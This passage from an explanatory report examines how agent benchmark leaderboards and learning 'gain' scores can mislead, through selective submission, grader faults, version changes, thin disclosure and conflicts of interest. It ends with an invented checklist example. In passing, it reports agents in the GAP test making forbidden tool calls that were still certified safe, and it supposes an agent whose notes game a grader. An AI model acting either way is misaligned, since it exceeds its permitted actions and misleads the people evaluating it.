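The name on a row can also be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine harnesses, and its scores differ by up to 29.8 points, more than three times the 8.8-point spread of the top 30. Part of that range may reflect how much work each team put in. Three entries with the same model and named harness solved 198, 277 and 314 issues, presumably because the harness changed between submissions. Only 61 of the 134 entries had a single usable model label. Readers who want to credit a gain to a new memory method often can't tell from the leaderboard what else was different.

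### Submitting only the best result

A developer can also raise its ranking by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. It found that some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the one they preferred, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

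Developers normally test many versions, but a reader who doesn't know about the other versions can't allow for the luck in the best score. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would on average be about 8 points above the versions' true score.

Chatbot Arena's operators could count the private versions because every comparison took place on their site. Agent benchmarks with public tasks are harder to monitor. A developer can run SWE-bench any number of times on its own computers and submit once, and no submission rule would reveal how many attempts came first. Cost is the main restraint, but it does little to deter a large company. A full pass through Continual Learning Bench cost between $8 and $63 for the systems on its leaderboard.

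Asawa and colleagues themselves ran all 12 systems on Continual Learning Bench, so selective submission by developers can't explain the current scores. The leaderboard ranks only systems that have completed all six streams. If outside developers start submitting results, this rule will stop them from leaving out their worst stream, but they could still submit the best of ten runs.

### Why gain is especially exposed

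Gain is the difference between two scores and is usually much smaller than either. An error that hardly matters for a score can therefore greatly distort the gain. Suppose an agent truly solves 60% of tasks without experience and 75% with it. The table shows how some of the faults described above would change its measured gain, assuming the grader skips solved and unsolved tasks equally often.

| Fault | Stateless score | Stateful score | Gain |
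|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| The grader skips half of the tasks in both runs | 30 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| The grader skips a fifth of the tasks in the stateless run | 48 | 75 | 27 |
| The grader skips a fifth of the tasks in the stateful run | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A tenth of the tasks crash in the stateful run, and the evaluator leaves them out | 60 | 83 | 23 |

In the last row, the crashes are among the tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed.

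Subtracting one run's score from the other's removes an error only if the error adds the same number of points to both. A grader that skips half of the tasks in both runs still halves the measured gain. Faults that affect one run more than the other are worse, and there are good reasons to expect them. A stateful agent has a longer context, so it is more likely to reach a length or time limit. It may also have learned to end tasks differently. For example, if its notes include advice to transfer difficult customers to a human, HAL's grader would have run more often with the notes than without them. The agent would then have appeared to learn even if it solved no more tasks.

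The same problem can arise when the grader is updated between the baseline run and the stateful run. The airline update in τ²-bench changed scores by −7 to +2.5 points, enough to create or hide many of the gains that published methods report. Re-scoring only one of the two runs with the new grader would have the same effect.

Selection also inflates gains more than single scores, because a gain contains the errors of two scores. With the same standard deviation of 4 points for each score, a developer who tried 27 equally good versions, each with its own baseline, and published the largest gain would overstate it by about 11 points on average, compared with 8 for a single score. Picking an unusually weak baseline inflates the gain as much as picking an unusually strong stateful run, and is less likely to be noticed because few leaderboards display the baseline.

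The Continual Learning Bench leaderboard doesn't list an agent's score without learning. Readers have to subtract gain from reward to find it, and this doesn't work for the overall ranking because the board normalises the two with different baselines. GPT-5.4 with the notepad has a gain of 7.8% in the paper and 15.6% on the board. Its reward differs by only 2.4 points, so someone comparing rewards alone would hardly notice that the estimated gain had doubled.

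## Checking a leaderboard result without peer review

Peer review usually misses errors such as a grader that never ran or a cost that the software counted twice. In peer review, a conference or journal asks other researchers to read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. These reviewers judge whether the question matters, whether the experiment can answer it, and whether the results support the claims. They rarely rerun the agents, which can cost thousands of dollars. Their review also doesn't cover rows added to the leaderboard after the paper's acceptance, or tasks changed in a later version.

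### What reviewers check

MemoryArena is a benchmark in which agents must use what they learned in earlier sessions to shop, plan group trips, search the web and solve problems in mathematics and physics. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper on it, *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for its main programme.

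The reviewers mostly criticized the design and claims. One argued that a failure blamed on memory was due to the search method that looks up old notes. Another pointed out that parts of the benchmark were small, with only 40 mathematics problems and 20 physics problems, and that many of the main experiments used a single model to do the tasks. The submission also didn't formally define one of its scores.

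He and colleagues replied with the missing definition, results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a new experiment. They gave the agent the correct outcomes of earlier steps to test whether it failed later steps only because of its early mistakes. The conference accepted in its decision that this was not the main cause of failure. The experiment is a useful control and improves the paper. But He and colleagues ran it themselves, so the reviewers still relied on scores they had not produced, and the exchange would probably not have revealed it if the grader had skipped a tenth of the tasks.

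### The status of three benchmarks

The ICML 2026 website lists Continual Learning Bench (Asawa and colleagues), but the entry gives only the title and abstract, not the track. The track matters because ICML also hosts workshops, which choose their own papers and usually review them less thoroughly. Some workshop tracks check little more than whether a paper suits the topic. Hugging Face's *icml 2026*, a community-made list of the conference's papers, contains 5,872 from the main conference and 4,943 from workshops, so "accepted at ICML" can mean either. When MCML (2026), a Munich research centre, announced its 88 papers at the conference, it identified 16 as workshop papers.

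Continual Learning Bench was probably a workshop paper. Its web address on the Hugging Face list lacks the word "poster", which appears in the addresses of main-conference papers. Some of the models that Asawa and colleagues tested came out in April, after MemoryArena's main-conference reviewers wrote their reviews in March. Neither clue is proof, so it is safer to write that the benchmark "appears in the ICML 2026 listings" than that it "passed peer review at ICML".

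The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) paper appeared at ICLR 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, so its peer-review status is clearer. Even so, it was Liu's audit of the published logs that revealed the skipped grading and doubled costs in HAL's data.

Scale AI launched RSI Bench with a blog post and a leaderboard. In some respects, its tasks are checked more thoroughly than they would be at a conference. According to Yi and Gosai, 26 automated checks examine each task's format, and a model compares the task with 43 criteria. These checks make it more likely that each task measures what it is supposed to, but they don't support the headline conclusion that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. That conclusion depends on how the scores are interpreted.

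### Waiting for review or relying on open logs

The main argument against waiting for peer review is that it is slow. The preprint by He and colleagues was public in February 2026, but the reviews came in mid-March, the decision came on 30 April, and the conference opened on 6 July. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about a month of each other. A leaderboard that waited for reviewers to approve every new model would mostly rank models that developers had already replaced.

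Public logs also let readers check things that a reviewer can't see in a paper. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the records of four published projects without running any agents. In GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe involved forbidden tool calls. In the logs of COPRA, a system that proves theorems, longer searches succeeded less often. The original publications reported neither result.

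Outsiders have no obligation to check a leaderboard result, whereas peer reviewers have a deadline and authors must answer them to get a paper accepted. The paper and the leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench have shown different scores for the same systems since at least October, with no public explanation. Launch claims also spread before anyone has time to check them, and one news report misread RSI Bench's main score.

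Peer reviewers are good at noticing a missing control, and someone with the logs can find tasks that the grader skipped. When a score has had neither kind of check, the reader has to do some of the checking.

### What benchmark papers leave out

How far a reader can check a leaderboard result depends on what the developers disclose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and it was no longer clear which version of the official harness had produced the score reported with it.

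They then examined 12 well-known benchmark papers. Eight introduced agent benchmarks and four introduced classical benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions or writes short programs. They scored each paper on each kind of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| Information | Agent papers | Classical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, choice of tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
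| Harness and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the agents or fully identified the software environment. Several named the environment by a tag, but maintainers can later attach the same tag to different software, so someone who follows the instructions next year may get a different test. A digest, a fingerprint calculated from the software's contents, would prevent this.

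Peer review did not ensure disclosure. The original SWE-bench paper appeared at ICLR 2024 but scored 0.20, partly because it did not report what the models cost to run or how many failures of each kind occurred.

The audit was a small pilot. One person scored each paper once, using only the abstract and the code repository for two of them, OSWorld and MLE-bench. Several scores were close calls, but changing three of the agent papers' scores by half a point each would move that group's mean by less than 0.04, so such disputes can't explain the difference between the groups.

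The inconsistent scoring of cost is a more serious weakness. MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it also reported training time. Without the cost category and the harness category, which applies only to agents, the mean is 0.48 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the others, which narrows the gap from 0.28 to 0.23. Removing only the harness category would slightly lower the agent papers' mean, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this category brings the mean down.

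A result with a low disclosure score may still be correct. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they think software that automatically records the details of every run would help more than stricter reviewing. Their audit covered only papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much developers disclose when they submit a leaderboard entry. Asawa and colleagues disclose more about cost than any of the eight agent papers, because they give a dollar figure for every system they tested.

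### Practical substitutes for review

**Central reruns.** HAL's team ran the agents itself, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000 (about $1.84 each), and shared the logs. When one team runs everything, developers can't submit only their best result, and each agent faces the same version of the test. But a fault in the shared software can affect many leaderboard rows at once, as happened with HAL's costs.

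Central reruns are harder to afford for self-improving agents, because each agent must work through a whole stream several times. Claude Opus 5's second run through Continual Learning Exam cost $721. At that price, $40,000 would pay for 55 runs, enough to test only five agents with five stateful and five stateless runs each.

An option that takes less work is to accept outside results and mark the ones somebody has checked. TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, and AgentFairBench, a benchmark for agents, both separate verified entries from unverified ones.

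"Verified" on a leaderboard can mean that the organisers reran the agent, regraded its saved answers, or only inspected its code, so it helps to check which. Regrading a stateful run can confirm its score, but confirming a gain also requires the stateless run. In the name SWE-bench Verified, the word refers to the tasks, which people checked for clear instructions and fair tests, and not to the scores on its leaderboard.

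Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a *rollout card*, a complete record of the run, with every score. It contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the files produced, the timing and any failures. It also lists the rules used to calculate the score from this record and includes a "drops manifest" of everything those rules left out. A reader who thinks that crashes should count as failures can then recalculate the score without paying for new runs. Masters and colleagues have released software for making these cards, along with 21 examples.

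For a self-improving agent, the record should also include the complete stateless run and a copy of the agent's memory taken before each task. Without these copies, nobody can tell which notes the agent had when it answered.

Even a detailed record can be wrong. HAL's airline logs, for example, attributed steps taken by the grader to the agents. Publishing logs also reveals answers, which is a problem if the evaluator wants to reuse the tasks. One solution is to share the logs privately with a few outside researchers until the tasks are retired, then publish them. A rollout card can state which parts are restricted and why.

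New tasks keep a benchmark difficult but make its averages hard to compare across versions. If a model averages 30% on 45 tasks and 10% on 15 harder ones added later, its overall score falls to 25% although the model hasn't changed. In the August talk, Asawa called the six streams of Continual Learning Bench its "1.0 release", and the paper invites contributors to add more. Yi and Gosai also plan to add tasks to RSI Bench.

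A leaderboard should give every combination of tasks and grader a version number and show that number in each row. When the version changes, the organisers should rerun a few older agents to measure how much the change alone moves the scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also suggest grouping rows that share a benchmark version and a harness, so that readers can see which scores are comparable.

### When the benchmark maker has something to sell

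Many of the organisations that can afford to build these benchmarks also sell something related to them. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI models, is closely involved in Continual Learning Bench. Four of the paper's ten authors list the company as an affiliation, and Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) names one of them, Vincent Sunn Chen, as a co-founder. Snorkel supported the project through a grant programme and hosts Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard. The Laude Institute also supported the project.

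Snorkel doesn't sell any of the 12 systems on the leaderboard, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them. It does benefit if customers believe that current models learn badly and that specialists need to check benchmark tasks. The choice of tasks and the wording of the conclusions therefore deserve closer scrutiny than the ranking. The same applies to RSI Bench, because Scale AI sells training data and low scores could increase demand for that data.

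Even researchers with no product to sell can prefer a particular result. Asawa said in the talk that he believes in methods that train a model's weights. The paper's finding that memory systems do poorly fits that view, but the benchmark has not yet tested any weight-training methods.

The conflict of interest is most direct when a company compares its own product with others, as in RELAI.ai's test of RELAI-VCL. The company can tune its own method for weeks and run competing methods with their default settings, which makes the comparison unfair even if every published score is accurate.

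Rejecting such results outright would also be unfair, and would leave very little evidence, since companies pay for many of the largest experiments. It is better to ask everyone for the same evidence and to check most closely the decisions that could have helped the company, such as how much tuning each method received. Results from people without a stake in the product are especially valuable. For example, Mem0 is both a research method and a commercial product. Asawa and colleagues don't sell it, so their results for it are better evidence for a buyer than similar results from its developers.

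### A checklist for a claimed gain

In this invented example, a company submits NoteKeeper, a memory system it sells, to a leaderboard with 200 tasks, 50 in each of four domains. The leaderboard lists the result as "NoteKeeper with Model M, score 68.0, gain +9.0". The company announces that NoteKeeper "learns from experience across domains".

The table shows what a reader might find by reading the logs and writing to the company. A reader with little time should start with the baseline, because a wrong baseline can account for an entire gain.

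| Check | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Is it the same agent, reset before each task? | No. The baseline of 59.0 is Model M in a simpler harness. NoteKeeper averages 62.0 when reset, so its harness adds 3 points without any experience. |
| Seeds | How many runs were there, and which one is in the row? | Three runs with memory scored 68.0, 65.0 and 65.0, and the row shows the best. Their average is 66.0. Three reset runs scored 62.0, 61.0 and 63.0. The gain is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 7.2. |
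| Domains | Does one domain supply most of the gain? | Yes. The gains are 13.3 points for databases, 2.0 for coding, 0.7 for customer service and 0.0 for web research. Without databases, the average is 0.9. |
| Budget | Did both versions use the same resources? | No. The runs with memory used 30% more tokens, and nobody has tested the reset agent with that many. |
| Held-out tasks | Did the developer tune the system on these tasks? | Only on the coding tasks, so the coding gain doesn't count. |
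| Version | Did every run use the same tasks and grader? | The 59.0 comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark. All six NoteKeeper runs used version 1.2. |
| Logs | Are all attempts present and graded? | Yes, all 1,200. The saved notes on databases contain table names and units, not answers to later questions. |
| Who ran it | Has anyone without a stake repeated it? | No. The company ran everything. |

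A missing answer should make the claim narrower, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. If the company had kept no reset runs, NoteKeeper might still have learned a lot, but the row would show only that the whole system scored higher than Model M did in a simpler harness.

In this case, the gain shrinks from 9 points to 4, and most of that comes from the database domain. The results don't support the claim about learning "across domains", because the other three domains show almost no gain. The company also couldn't claim that NoteKeeper is a better use of money than extra attempts, because the reset agent never had the same budget.

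The database result is more promising. With its notes, NoteKeeper gave 20 more correct answers in 150 attempts, and it appears from the logs to have reused facts about the tables. But the result stands out only because it was the largest of four gains, and the largest of several results tends to be partly luck. A fair version of the claim would be: "In the developer's own tests, NoteKeeper's notes helped Model M answer more questions about a database it had already worked with, using about 30% more tokens overall." The most useful next test would be for an outside group to run NoteKeeper on a new database, with and without its notes, using the same token budget.
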